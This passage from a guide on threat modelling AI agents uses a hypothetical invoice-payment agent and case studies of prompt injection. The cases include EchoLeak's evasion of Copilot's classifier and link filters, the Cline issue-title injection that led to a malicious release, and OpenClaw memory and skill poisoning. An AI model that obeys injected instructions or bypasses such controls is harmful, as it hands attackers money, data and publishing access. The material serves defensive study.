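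The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a similar arrangement at PwC Singapore for an agent that drafts reports. A use case owner answers for responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls, and another team builds and maintains the agent.

However, a senior risk owner may not understand the risk. If the finance director believes that a filter has eliminated prompt injection, their signature means little. Sotiropoulos suggests training risk owners in threat modelling alongside developers, which seems worthwhile.

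### What the official texts require

None of the main official texts on AI security calls for a dedicated security architect. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) gives duties mainly to organisations, according to their role in the supply chain. Developers create or adapt AI systems, System Operators deploy them, and Data Custodians control data permissions.

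The code became the basis for a European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which published it, kept the same groups and most of the wording. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. WiredGov reported in January 2026 that the UK would soon update its code to match.

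Both texts require Developers and System Operators to analyse threats and manage risks, and to repeat the work when they add or change a setting. Staff must receive AI security training suited to their roles. A Developer that cannot resolve a threat must tell the System Operator, which must tell the users. The System Operator then chooses controls that fit its corporate risk tolerance. Neither text requires a named individual to set that tolerance or accept the remaining risk, or requires the builder and the approver to be different people.

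This leaves a gap when a company builds its own agent. The invoice company is both Developer and System Operator, so when it passes on unresolved threats, it is reporting to itself. It could probably comply with one person filling every role.

Sotiropoulos recommends that larger organisations require a completed threat model before approving a major deployment. The UK government's *Secure by Design* page lists security architects among the people its approach affects, separately from developers and senior responsible owners, but the listing does not require anyone to hire one.

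The Five Eyes agencies, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, are more direct about ownership, although they don't ask for a dedicated architect either. They tell organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies, and to assign responsibility clearly for errors and adverse outcomes. In their example, several agents jointly approve payments, each handling a small part of the task. When a payment goes wrong, the scattered logs make it hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error, or who was responsible. Naming a risk owner in advance, such as the finance director, settles who is accountable even when the cause is unclear.

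### Whether the job needs its own post

Aurelius and Vitruvius call AI security a specialist domain that traditional application security skills cannot fully cover, and David C's experience with his colleagues supports this. Agents also change often, and an architect who fits reviews around another job will miss some changes.

Cost is the obvious objection. The 1,200 hours the invoice agent saves are less than one clerk's working year, so a full-time architect for this agent alone would probably cost more than the agent saves. Suitable architects are also scarce. Aurelius and Vitruvius report that enthusiasm for agents often outpaces the capacity to review them, and that some teams respond by deploying agents outside the governed platform. If every agent has to wait for one overworked specialist, the rule may lead to more unreviewed agents.

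AI security specialists can also become separated from the main security team, contrary to the Five Eyes agencies' advice to keep AI security within established frameworks. A specialist might spend months on prompt injection while everyone assumes someone else is protecting the payment service's password.

None of these documents shows that organisations with a dedicated architect have fewer incidents, so companies have to decide by weighing the arguments. The objections are convincing reasons not to set up a separate department, but much weaker reasons not to give the duties to a named person. Any agent that can do serious harm should have an architect with the authority to block its release, preferably someone in the main security team. Whether this is a full-time job depends on how many agents the company has and how often they change.

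Large companies can ration the architect's time. In an example from IMDA, the drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Lower-level agents get a quick, light review, and higher-level agents go to enterprise architecture review.

A small organisation needs only three people for these roles, because the builder can also be the operator, but should not be the architect or the risk owner. At the invoice company, the three could be a developer, an IT security lead who acts as architect for a few days each quarter, and the finance director. If nobody on staff has the knowledge, the company can hire an outside architect for the design and first release, and agree on which later changes require another visit. These should include any new tool, data source or model, and any higher limit. Without this agreement, the architect might not learn about the supplier emails until a year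 later. ETSI also recommends independent security testers, who can give a small company a second opinion.

Sotiropoulos offers lighter methods for small teams, including reusable threat-modelling templates in free diagramming tools and a wiki page that records how they assess risk. He thinks formal approval of threat models does not apply to small organisations. But his example is a small team releasing a language model, and his advice is a poor fit for a small company whose agent can spend £400,000. It is reasonable to ask that company for a one-page approval signed by its finance director.

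### When a provider runs the platform

Many companies will rent an agent from a provider that runs the model, the harness and the servers, and connect it to their own systems. Aurelius and Vitruvius say their pattern is unnecessary for organisations that use only managed services, where the provider is responsible for the agent infrastructure. But they add that some of the controls become relevant once even one agent has access to files or other software, a caveat that customers could easily forget.

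Suppose the invoice company rents its agent. The provider secures the platform and has an audit certificate for it. The company reads the certificate, connects its mailbox and gives the agent a payment credential with no spending limit. Then a hostile invoice arrives, and the agent sends £400,000 to a thief. The provider points out that its platform worked as designed and used a valid credential that the company had issued. The company replies that the provider supplied an agent that followed a stranger's instructions.

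The provider and the customer had each done some of the security work, but neither had modelled an agent that reads strangers' email and can spend without limit. The provider could hardly have modelled it alone, because it didn't know what the customer would connect to the agent.

The official texts leave room for this failure. ETSI requires both Developers and System Operators to limit an AI system's permissions to what it needs, so each may assume that the other has checked. Due diligence on an external provider is required, but obtaining assurance that an outside party can handle the risks it is responsible for is only recommended.

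An audit certificate doesn't close the gap either. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* ask platform providers for audit policies on matters such as deployment infrastructure, integrations and monitoring, but a provider can do well on all of these while a customer's payment credential has no limit. The Alliance's *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* matter just as much because they ask customers to check that providers' attestations meet the customers' own control objectives. The check should also cover the companies the provider relies on.

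The same person should own the risk whether the agent is rented or built in-house. The UK Department for Education's *Roles and responsibilities* page assigns risk decisions to senior responsible officers for both vendor-supplied services and those the department builds. Similarly, the finance director would still own the risk of a rented invoice agent.

IMDA advises customers to settle each side's obligations in the contract and, where gaps remain, to reconsider whether the deployment is within their risk tolerance. It suggests asking for narrowly scoped access keys, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If the provider can't supply these, the customer can look for an alternative or give the agent less to do. The invoice company could have the agent prepare payments for a clerk to release. The company should also find out who can stop the agent at night and how much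 notice the provider will give before changing the model.

When a vendor's software comes with an agent, MSD by default restricts the agent to that vendor's own ecosystem, because vendors test their agents there and may not have tested actions that cross into other systems. Under the same default, a rented invoice agent could not use the payment service until the architect had modelled the connection and the finance director had agreed to it.

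## Mapping the system and choosing a threat-modelling method

Before the finance director can agree to let the invoice agent use the payment service, the architect has to explain what could go wrong and what would limit the damage. In most threat-modelling methods, the architect does this by answering four questions, which Shostack (2024) explains one by one in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*.

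To answer "What are we working on?", the team needs a shared picture of the system. Shostack, a consultant who spent years on threat modelling at Microsoft, prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" implies that the team must analyse the whole system every time, including parts it finished long ago. If the developer is changing the invoice agent's prompt, the team can focus on the prompt and whatever it affects.

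The question "What can go wrong?" is worded plainly so that people without security training can answer it. A clerk might reply that suppliers often send the same invoice twice, a detail that a security specialist could easily overlook.

For each threat, the team then decides whether to reduce the risk, remove the feature that causes it, transfer the risk to someone else or accept it. At the invoice company, only the finance director can accept a risk.

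Last, the team asks whether it did a good job. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* changes "a good job" to "a good enough job". Shostack thinks the change helps beginners but distracts from long-term results, such as whether later security tests find fewer serious problems.

### Drawing data and authority

Architects usually draw the system as a data-flow diagram. A basic one contains external entities, processes, data stores and the data flows between them, according to *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). In the invoice system, a supplier is an external entity, the harness and the model are processes, the supplier records are a data store, and an emailed invoice is a data flow. The architect then marks the trust boundaries on the diagram. Shostack considers the diagram optional and accepts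 any sketch that gets the team to agree on what it is working on.

In a data-flow diagram of an agent, an arrow from the harness to the payment service shows that a payment request travels between them, but not whose permission the request uses or whose words led to it. OpenAI therefore wants a threat model to show the authority path as well as the data flow. It also suggests treating the agent as an actor inside the business, not only as a service the business calls.

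*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that a data-flow diagram alone could miss. The paper is about Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The protocol relies on signed mandates, which record what the user has authorised and can't be altered without detection.

In the attack, a user asks an agent to buy one camera for no more than $50. An earlier prompt change has made the agent's consent check more likely to accept exceptions. The merchant states in its catalogue that the purchase may need up to $80 of authorisation, and its quote tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming a payee. The agent turns this into a mandate for up to $80 that doesn't restrict who receives the money. The user sees the extra $30 described as headroom and approves. The merchant then charges $80, and every signature is valid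 because the merchant influenced the mandate before anyone signed it. The researchers demonstrated this on their own test system because no complete public deployment was available.

The map of the invoice agent below therefore has one column for permission and one for influence. It includes the £5,000 approval threshold but no limit on the total, because the company hasn't set one yet.

| Flow | Permission it uses | Who can influence it | Trust boundary it crosses |
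|---|---|---|---|
| An email arrives in the mailbox | None needed | Anyone who knows the address | Outside world to company |
| The harness puts the email in the model's context | The agent's right to read the mailbox | Whoever wrote the email | Untrusted text to the agent's instructions |
| Supplier records and purchase orders enter the context | The agent's right to read them | Staff who edit the records, and suppliers who gave the details | Finance records to agent |
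| Standing instructions and tool descriptions enter the context | The developer's right to configure the agent | The developer and the tool vendors | Developer and vendors to agent |
| The model sends a tool request to the harness | None of its own | Everyone whose text is in the context | Model to ordinary software |
| The harness sends a payment request | The agent's payment credential, which the finance director authorised | Everyone whose text is in the context | Agent to payment service |
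| The payment service asks a clerk to approve a payment over £5,000 | The clerk's right to approve | Everyone whose text is in the context | Payment service to person |
| The agent refers a mismatched invoice to a clerk | The agent's right to refer | Everyone whose text is in the context | Agent to person |
| The payment service instructs the bank | The company's authority over its account | Everyone who influenced the request, within the service's rules | Company to bank |
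| A confirmation returns to the context | The payment service's right to reply | Whoever runs the payment service | Payment service to agent |

In the sixth row, the agent acts with the finance director's authority, but a stranger can influence what it does. This is the confused deputy problem, and the architect can find it on the map before knowing how an attacker would word the email.

The map has no row for memory because the agent is scoped to have none. The architect should still check that the harness doesn't keep notes from one invoice to the next by default.

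The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's addendum on securing agentic AI, released for consultation in October 2025, has system owners map the agent's workflow and trace untrusted data through it to find where that data could reach a sensitive action. NVIDIA's taint tracing would mark every payment as tainted while the agent runs, but an architect working from the map can trace each field of a payment request separately.

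The amount comes from the invoice, so a stranger can influence it, although the agent can compare it with the purchase order. The model writes the payment reference as free text. The bank account number should come from the supplier record, but the model copies it into the request, and a malicious email could cause the model to write a different one. If the payment service looked up the account number itself, the email could not affect that field.

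### STRIDE at the payment step

STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, is the usual starting point for finding threats. The name stands for six categories of threat, and the analyst considers which of them apply to each element of the diagram. The list below applies STRIDE to the moment when the agent requests a payment.

| Category | Meaning | Example at the payment step |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | A thief steals the agent's payment credential and sends requests directly |
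| Tampering | Changing something without permission | An intruder alters the account number on its way to the payment service |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when nobody can prove it | The log shows that the agent paid, but not which email led to the payment |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong person | The payment reference carries details of another supplier |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | A flood of requests delays payments to real suppliers |
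| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers one should not have | A stranger who can only send email gets the agent to make a payment |

Prompt injection fits under STRIDE's elevation of privilege category, but the category's name is unlikely to lead an analyst to it. Diagramming tools may not help much either. Those described in *ThreatForest* (2026) suggest stock threats based on the type of element and whether a flow crosses a trust boundary. They treat the model like any other process, so they are unlikely to flag that it may follow instructions in the text it reads. *ASTRIDE* (2025) tries to fill this gap by adding a seventh category for attacks specific to agents.

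### STPA-Sec at the same step

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety-engineering method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and STPA-Sec extends it to security. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners are worried about failures between components, and they recommend both methods for finding them. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) similarly describes STPA as a method for systems whose components may each be working as designed.

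The analyst begins with losses, the outcomes the organisation wants to avoid. For the invoice company, these include paying money it does not owe and failing to pay a supplier on time. The analyst then identifies hazards, the conditions that could lead to a loss, such as the payment service releasing money for an invoice that is not due. Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The finance director sets the limits, the agent sends requests to the payment service, and the service returns confirmations.

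Each request is a control action, and the analyst works out how it could be unsafe. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways this can happen, which apply to the payment request as follows.

| The request is | Example at the payment step |
|---|---|
| Absent | The agent overlooks a valid invoice, and the supplier stops delivering |
| Incorrect | The agent pays the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names |
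| Mistimed | The agent reads a supplier's bank details just before a clerk corrects them, and pays the old account |
| Out of sequence | The agent requests payment before it has looked up the purchase order |
| Prolonged | The agent goes on requesting payment for an invoice that the company has already paid |
| Stopped early | An email contains three invoices, and the agent pays only the first |

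The repeated payment could happen without any attack or malfunction. A supplier who has not yet received the money sends a reminder with the original invoice attached. The agent compares the invoice with the supplier record and purchase order, and all three match, as they did the first time. The agent can read purchase orders but has no tool for marking one as paid, so it requests the payment again. The amount is below £5,000, and the payment service accepts it. If this happened with one invoice in a hundred, the company would pay an extra £36,000 a year.

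The analyst turns this into a constraint requiring the payment service to refuse a second payment for the same supplier and invoice number. STPA-Sec also considers who might cause the unsafe action on purpose. Here, a dishonest supplier could resend its old invoices.

STRIDE would probably not have helped an analyst find the repeated payment, because nobody impersonates anyone, alters anything or gains a privilege. STPA's checklist, however, doesn't include stolen credentials or missing logs. An analyst could still identify them as causes of an unsafe payment, but the checklist wouldn't prompt them to.

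In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts, using tools to list events, change events and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and tells the user's colleagues why. This happens without an attacker and with every tool working correctly.

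The researchers started by listing the people affected and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so a privacy leak is a loss. From that loss the researchers derived a requirement that notification emails contain only essential details, and then an exact rule that no email may contain data that should be kept private from its recipient. A second rule requires the agent to notify every attendee after each change. They wrote the tools and rules in a formal modelling language and used software to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules and found none with them. It checked the reasoning on a model of the calendar agent, not a working product, and the result depends on correct privacy labels.

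The main objection to STPA is the labour it requires. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios leading to them. A general-purpose coding agent would produce far more. The invoice agent has only two control actions, requesting a payment and referring an invoice. At the same ratio, it would produce eight unsafe control actions and 32 scenarios, which is a manageable amount of work for an agent that can spend £400,000.

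### What ATLAS, OWASP and MAESTRO add

STRIDE and STPA-Sec are ways of thinking, and both depend on what the analyst already knows. Three other resources supply some of that knowledge.

ATLAS is the nonprofit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage, from gaining access to causing damage, which helps the architect work out how a hostile email might lead, step by step, to a stolen payment. It won't reveal the repeated invoice, because it covers only attackers' methods. *ATAG* (2025) found that ATLAS dealt mainly with traditional machine learning. Later that year, MITRE began adding techniques for agents, such as poisoning an agent's memory. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend ATLAS for threat modelling, but warn that it may still miss attacks unique to agents.

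The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications is published by a nonprofit foundation best known for its list of common web vulnerabilities. It covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, compromised supply chains, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in an agent, and rogue agents that depart from their intended purpose.

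The architect can go through this list in an afternoon. Threats to communication between agents don't apply, because the invoice agent works alone. Exploitation of trust does, because a hijacked agent could write the clerk a convincing reason to approve a payment of £7,200. The list covers problems common to many agents, so it doesn't cover this company's purchase orders or its £5,000 threshold.

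MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. The analyst looks for threats within each layer and then for threats that pass between layers. For example, if someone plants a false bank account in the supplier records, the threat begins in data operations and reaches the payment service through the model and the harness.

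An analyst using STRIDE can follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tool use if the diagram shows them. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to a network-monitoring agent, overstates the difference between the methods when it argues that STRIDE and the OWASP lists cannot do this. MAESTRO does make it harder to leave the logs or the model supplier off the diagram. MAESTRO suits a company that builds much of its own agent platform better than one that rents an agent and controls only two or three of its layers.

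### How complete the resulting lists are

There is little evidence on which method finds the most threats. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues used one company's software to compare three methods designed for AI systems. The software reads customers' emails and attachments and produces market reports. They checked the results against the nine applicable categories in OWASP's separate top 10 for language-model applications.

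The STRIDE-based method covered three of the nine and missed prompt injection, although the system's main job is reading outside email. The other two methods each covered four, including prompt injection. None of the three covered supply-chain threats or excessive agency (OWASP's term for giving a model more power or independence than it needs), which is a worrying gap for anyone modelling an agent.

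The study covered a single system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which categories. The three methods also date from 2024, before most companies had agents to model. The finding about STRIDE applies to one adaptation of it, and an analyst who already knew about prompt injection could have listed it under elevation of privilege. But a method is supposed to help people who don't already know about a threat. One of the company's developers called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" after reading the results.

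Aviv and colleagues tested STRIDE-GPT, a tool in which a language model applies STRIDE, against a larger list of 48 threats to Google's payments protocol, which they had compiled using MAESTRO. They ran the tool once on each of five ways of deploying the protocol. Its 124 threat scenarios fully matched 19 of the 48 threats, partly matched 13 and missed 16. The scenarios included no threats that were not already on the list. The tool did worst on threats to accountability, such as missing audit trails, where it missed four of seven.

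We can't conclude from these figures that MAESTRO is better than STRIDE, because the researchers used their own list as the standard and compared a careful human study with single runs of an automated tool. A person using STRIDE, or a newer model, might have found more. But two outside specialists agreed that the 16 missed threats were genuine and distinct, so a company relying on the tool alone would have had gaps in its threat model.

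Automated analysis has its own risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to AI tools that do safety analysis, and identifies hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the result. The invoice company can reasonably have a language model suggest threats, but the architect should check them against the map and look for any the model missed.

People seem to agree more about how serious a threat is than about which threats exist. When eight independent raters scored a sample of the payments threats, their scores fell in the same severity band as the researchers' in 111 of 120 cases. The raters had a detailed scoring guide, which would have helped, but the result still suggests that a team should worry more about threats missing from its list than about the exact scores of those on it.

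No published trial appears to compare STPA-Sec with STRIDE on the same agent. The case for STPA-Sec rests on worked examples, such as the calendar agent, and on the argument that agents fail through interactions.

### Choosing a combination

OpenAI advises starting with separate components, such as credentials, the runtime environment and tools, because these are easier to model than a whole system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners consider it insufficient to analyse components individually. Shostack is closer to OpenAI's position. He advises each team to focus on the part it is working on, and warns that the team can act on less of the analysis as its scope widens.

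Shostack's warning is serious for a large company with dozens of agents, but the invoice agent is small enough for the architect to examine it both ways. The architect can apply STRIDE to each row of the map, check the OWASP agentic list for threats that STRIDE's categories don't suggest, and then use STPA-Sec on the payment request alone. MAESTRO becomes worth the extra effort if the company starts building its own platform or connects several agents. ATLAS will be more useful when the company designs its tests.

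The combination matters less than involving people who know the work. The repeated invoice came from a clerk's ordinary knowledge of suppliers. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also cite earlier research that found written descriptions of a system were sometimes more useful than its diagram for checking whether a threat list was complete. It would be sensible to give reviewers both.

### Common faults

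A common mistake is to draw the agent as one box with arrows in and out. This hides where a stranger's email joins the developer's instructions, and it hides the boundary between the model, which may do anything, and the harness, which follows fixed rules. A reader can't tell from the diagram whether the £5,000 threshold is in the prompt or the payment service.

Teams also leave out tool descriptions, because they look like documentation. But these descriptions are part of the model's context and affect which tool it calls and how. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommend a standard format that avoids persuasive language. Aviv and colleagues add that a malicious description can persist and the model may treat it much like an instruction. If the payment tool's vendor rewrites its description,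 the invoice agent may behave differently even though the company has changed nothing.

Leaving the agent's memory out of the diagram causes similar problems. A team that models one task at a time may overlook how a note saved during one task, such as a supplier's supposed new bank account, can affect a payment weeks later.

The most common fault may be that a workshop produces a long list of threats that everyone agrees are serious, but nobody is responsible for dealing with them. The developers in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study said they would need clear ownership, templates and integration with their existing work-tracking system before they could adopt any of the methods.

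### What a finished entry contains

OpenAI wants a threat model to identify the controls and accountable owners for consequential effects, and clear triggers for another review. An entry can meet this with six fields: the source of the threat, its path through the map, the effect, the control that limits the effect, the control's owner, and the change that should prompt another review. The control's owner has to make sure it works, but whoever that is, the finance director still owns the remaining risk.

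| Field | Hostile invoice | Repeated invoice | Changed tool description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A stranger who emails the mailbox | A supplier sending a reminder | The payment tool's vendor, or someone who has broken into its systems |
| Path | Email, model's context, payment request | Reminder, model's context, matching records, second payment request | Vendor's update, model's context, payment request |
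| Effect | Payments to a thief of up to £5,000 each and £400,000 in total | The company pays twice, by up to £5,000 a time without approval | The agent fills in requests wrongly and pays the wrong account, within the same limits as a hostile invoice |
| Limiting control | The payment service requires approval above £5,000. Nothing yet limits the payee or the total | None yet. The payment service should refuse a repeated supplier and invoice number | The £5,000 threshold only. The harness should load only descriptions that the architect has approved |
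| Owner | Finance director, who sets the payment limits | Developer, who will add the check | IT security lead, who approves tool changes |
| Trigger for review | A new source of text, a new model or a higher limit | A change to purchase orders or the payment service | Any update to the tool |

The path should name every step, because the company could put a control at any of them. The control should be deterministic, so an instruction in the prompt to ignore suspicious emails doesn't qualify.

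An entry should also record any missing controls. One of these three threats has no control, and the other two have only the £5,000 threshold. Recording these gaps gives the architect written grounds for blocking the release until the company adds the missing controls.

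## Modelling attacks that turn data into instructions

The map of the invoice agent shows that everyone whose text is in the model's context can influence a payment request. The architect still has to work out what each of those people could make the agent do. One threat-modelling session can cover this if it focuses on the boundary between instructions and data, which the model does not enforce.

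### Running the session

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends source-sink analysis, a technique from ordinary software security. An attacker needs both a source, which is any way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. Lecture slides from UT Austin also include accidental sources, such as an out-of-date file, so the team should consider more than hostile actors. OpenAI's guide for heads of security suggests tracing the path from the source to the harmful effect and finding the independent boundary that limits it.

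The architect leads the session. The developer brings the full context from one real invoice, and a clerk explains how suppliers behave. They then work through five steps.

1. List every source of text that reaches the model. The copied context is a better guide than the diagram because it includes things people forget, such as file names and error messages.
2. Write down who can change each source. It is best to do this field by field, because a supplier record that only clerks can edit may contain an address that the supplier typed into a form.
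3. Assume that the model obeys the text, and trace every action it could then take. Include anything the agent can save where another program or agent will read it later.
4. Find the first independent control on the path, and work out how much harm a request could do without breaking its rule.
5. Write a threat entry, and record any missing control.

The assumption in step 3 is deliberately pessimistic. Recent models resist most injections, but the session is meant to find the limits that still hold when the model fails. The team can later estimate how often it fails.

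A control is independent if the attacker's text cannot change its decision. The £5,000 threshold qualifies because the payment service only compares two numbers. A second model that screens incoming email is separate from the agent, but it reads the same hostile text, so an attacker can write the email to target both. A clerk's approval is independent only if the clerk can check the facts without relying on the agent's account.

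### How text from each source gains influence

The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent's failure to separate instructions from content "instruction boundary collapse" and treats it as the main mechanism behind indirect prompt injection. The failure can involve any text in the agent's context, but the sources of that text differ in who can write to them, how long their influence lasts and what an investigator would find afterwards.

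User input is supposed to contain instructions, so the model gives it a lot of weight, even though users may paste in text that someone else wrote. This is dangerous because the agent may have more authority than the user. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and can write to most files. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. An investigator would see an authorised agent doing maintenance at an employee's request. The input normally stops influencing the agent when the session ends, but the deleted logs are not restored.

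When an agent retrieves documents or email, search software selects passages that seem relevant and the harness adds them to the context. The attacker's text must therefore seem relevant, and it works best if it reads like ordinary business writing. In an attack that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025, an email about a company restructuring claimed that the reader's assistant was authorised to submit an employee's name and address to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in tests with one particular user request. OpenAI argues that detecting such an email is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the background needed to judge it. The email remains dangerous while it stays in the mailbox, because any later session may retrieve it. The log would contain an ordinary search with a relevant result.

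Web pages are easier for an attacker to use because anyone can publish one and the agent may find it unprompted. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates such an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps. An instruction embedded in a web page made the agent output the attacker's chosen text instead of completing the user's task. The output was harmless, but OpenClaw can also administer the computer it runs on. A hostile page can affect every agent that visits it. Its owner can restore innocent text before anyone investigates, so investigators can't tell what the agent read if the log contains only the page's address.

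Tool results enter the context after each call, and developers easily overlook them because they chose the tool themselves. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. The tool need not be malicious, since a lookup in the company's own database might return a delivery note that a supplier wrote. The model receives the note alongside the trusted fields, and the log shows a successful call to an approved tool. If the note stays in the database, the next lookup will return it again. Otherwise, its influence ends with the session.

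The harness loads tool descriptions before the agent calls any tool, so a description can influence the model earlier than a tool result can. It can also affect how the model uses other tools, in every session, until someone removes it. Deng and colleagues show a related attack using skills, which are add-on packages that give OpenClaw new abilities. A malicious skill silently replaced a legitimate function, so an ordinary request produced output that the attacker controlled. They also cite an audit that found vulnerabilities in about 26% of community-contributed skills, though a vulnerable skill is not necessarily malicious. If a log records calls but not descriptions, it will show the agent using a tool with the expected name but will lack the description that explains the agent's odd behaviour.

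An attacker can also poison an agent's memory by getting false or hostile text into the notes the agent saves for later. Deng and colleagues planted an invented policy rule in OpenClaw's memory, and in later sessions the agent refused a harmless request, citing the rule.

Suppose the invoice company gave its agent a memory to learn suppliers' habits. In March, a fraudulent email announces new bank details for a supplier. The agent makes no payment, but it saves the details in a note. In April, a genuine invoice arrives from that supplier, and the agent pays it using the account number in the note. The April log would contain a genuine invoice from a real supplier and a matching purchase order, with no hostile text from outside. Deleting the March email would not help, because the note would remain in memory. If several agents share a memory, one note can affect all of them, so the team should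 find out what can cause an agent to save a note, whether the note records its source and which other agents read it.

Messages from other agents can hide where text came from. One agent might read supplier email and pass a summary to another that makes payments. If the summary repeats an attacker's instruction, the paying agent receives it from a trusted agent and logs it as an authenticated internal message. The attacker's influence lasts as long as any agent in the group keeps the text. In another hypothetical example from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, a malicious tool sends instructions to one agent, which compromises a second agent because the two trust each other, and the attack reaches sensitive data.

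There is less evidence about attacks between agents than about attacks through email or web pages. Xu and colleagues describe research on the risks of interacting agents as largely exploratory. They treat instruction boundary collapse as only an aggravating factor when malicious information spreads between agents, since an agent can pass on a falsehood that contains no instruction.

### EchoLeak

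EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives an account from Aim Labs, the research group that found it. An attacker only had to email an employee to obtain internal data through the steps below.

| Step | Control in place | Why it did not stop the attack |
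|---|---|---|
| The email reaches Copilot | A classifier that looks for injection attempts | The email never mentioned AI and read like a request to the employee |
| An employee asks a question, and Copilot retrieves the email and internal files | None that separated outside email from internal data | The model received both in one context |
| Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains the data | A filter that removes links to outside sites | The filter missed an alternative way of writing a link |
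| The browser loads the image automatically | A list of approved domains | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address on request |

The researchers also made the email long and divided it into sections on common topics such as staff onboarding and leave, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it. "Zero-click" means that the employee didn't have to click on anything, but someone still had to ask Copilot a question. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) therefore assumes in its threat model that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally during normal work.

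A team that ran the five steps on Copilot might have found the path and still reached the wrong conclusion. The list of approved domains was ordinary software outside the model, so it looked like the independent control that step 4 requires. It also worked as configured, because the browser contacted only an approved domain. The team would have discovered the problem only by asking what a request could do without breaking the rule. In this case, a request could make an approved service contact the attacker.

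Ravia puts the central fault earlier in the chain, where an email from outside the company causes the model to use internal data. He calls this an "LLM scope violation", and Reddy and Gujral class it as a failure of least privilege. Copilot therefore needed a rule, enforced outside the model, to prevent outside emails from triggering the use of internal data or, failing that, a reliable way to stop the data from leaving.

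The employee had little chance of noticing. The email contained an instruction never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer didn't cite it, and at worst the leak looked like a broken image. Ravia says that, to his group's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. A customer who had modelled the attack perfectly could have reduced how much Copilot could read, but would still have needed Microsoft to close the path.

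Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft confirmed that the flaw affected no customers. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10, in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). EchoLeak is good evidence that injection could get past several layers of protection in a widely used product, but not that attackers were using it to steal data.

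After the fix, STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) recorded another flaw that let an attacker obtain information through Copilot. This flaw has a lower rating of 7.1, and exploiting it requires some action by the user.

### The Cline release

On 21 December 2025, the developers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, added an agent to sort incoming issues on its GitHub page, where users report bugs. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands while analysing it. The software copied the issue's title directly into the model's prompt.

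In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) explains that a hostile title could cause the agent to install a software package that the attacker controlled. Installing the package would run the attacker's code without giving the model a chance to inspect it. The agent followed the title's instructions in every attempt Khan made on a copy of the project.

That code would run on a temporary machine that could read Cline's source code but not change it. However, every automated job in the project shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later builds. The attacker could push the genuine files out of the cache and leave altered ones in their place. Cline's nightly release job would then load the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the tokens Cline used to publish its software.

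Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several times to reach the company, but Cline did not act until he published his findings on 9 February. By then someone else had used the idea. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) recovered a malicious issue from 28 January that closely resembled tests Khan had run in a public copy of the project. Whoever opened the issue closed it about five minutes later and changed its title to "user error".

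Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of Khan's disclosure but deleted the wrong publishing token, leaving the exposed one active. The page Cline checked showed no active tokens. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. That version stayed available for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

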